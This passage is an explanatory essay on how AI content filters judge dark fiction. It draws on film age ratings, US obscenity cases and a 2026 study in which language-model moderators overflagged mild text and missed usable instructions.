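Tests of Anthropic's exchange classifier and of the picture stories suggested that context can also reduce an AI filter's false alarms, but neither test measured how well users could predict the filter's decisions.

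Film classification can soften borderline decisions because it has more than two ratings to choose from. The British Board of Film Classification, which sets UK age ratings, considers a film's context, theme and tone as well as content such as violence, sex and language. A dark or unsettling tone can raise a film's rating even if no single scene would, and a film about abuse can receive a lower rating than its subject might suggest if it treats the subject with care. This is closer to judging a whole story than *Miller* is, because the whole can count against a film as well as for it. A chatbot that knows a user's age could make similar distinctions, but a filter that can only allow or block has to treat a story unsuitable for a ten-year-old like one unsuitable for anyone.

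### Passages that no story can redeem

Some material is harmful no matter how good the surrounding work is. The clearest case is sexual abuse imagery of real children. Teaching American History's *Miller v. California* notes that the Supreme Court placed such imagery outside constitutional protection in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). The Court did not require it to be judged as part of a whole work. Making the image harms the child, even if the film around it is serious or condemns abuse.

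Usable instructions are a more common problem for chatbots. As with the nerve-agent recipe, a poisoner's recipe is just as usable in a novel that condemns him, and this is the best argument for passage-level rules. The novel's literary merit doesn't make the recipe less usable either, so a judge shouldn't weigh one against the other.

One way to tell the two kinds of case apart is to imagine cutting the passage out and giving it to someone who has never seen the rest. If it would do the same harm, the story can't make it harmless. The recipe would do the same harm, but a murderer's boast that he enjoyed the killing may not, because its effect depends on how the novel treats him. In *Bennett*, the court allowed any offending paragraph to be judged in isolation, which makes sense for a recipe but not for a character's thoughts.

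To apply this distinction, a filter has to recognise practical guidance, not just a sinister subject. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested whether four language models could do this by giving each one the same texts under three separate rules. One rule prohibited prominent offensive or sensitive language, another harmful intent, and the third usable guidance, such as concrete steps or details that someone could imitate.

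Under the first rule, the models were supposed to ignore mild, joking or quoted language, but they often flagged it anyway. On a set of online comments, they caught 83% to 94% of the violations, but false alarms reduced their overall accuracy to 57% to 63%. Under the third rule, the models missed many violations. On one set of social media posts, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught only 20% of the texts with usable guidance.

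The most relevant test used real conversations with chatbots in which the rules on intent and guidance required opposite verdicts. The models got both verdicts right only 6% to 17% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. One user asked how to kill a person and get away with it. The question suggests harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet the Llama model flagged it under both rules. Another user asked which piracy websites to avoid, and Llama flagged that as guidance too.

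The correct answers in this study came from applying fixed thresholds to another model's ratings. They were fairly trustworthy, since the majority verdict of five human annotators matched them on 98% of 200 sampled texts for guidance and 84% for intent. But the texts were comments, posts and chats, so the failure rates for fiction could be higher or lower.

If models behave similarly with stories, a company that sets its filter to allow dark fiction and block dangerous recipes may still get one that blocks a murderer's monologue and allows the recipe. A good story can't make a working recipe safe, as defenders of passage-level rules point out, but their rule protects people only if the filter can distinguish a recipe from a frightening scene.

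Even when a passage must be cut, a chatbot can often keep the rest of the story. Readers of a thriller need to believe that the chemist knows what he is doing, but they seldom need the quantities and temperatures. A chatbot could leave those out and still write the scene, which would remove the danger without judging the novel.
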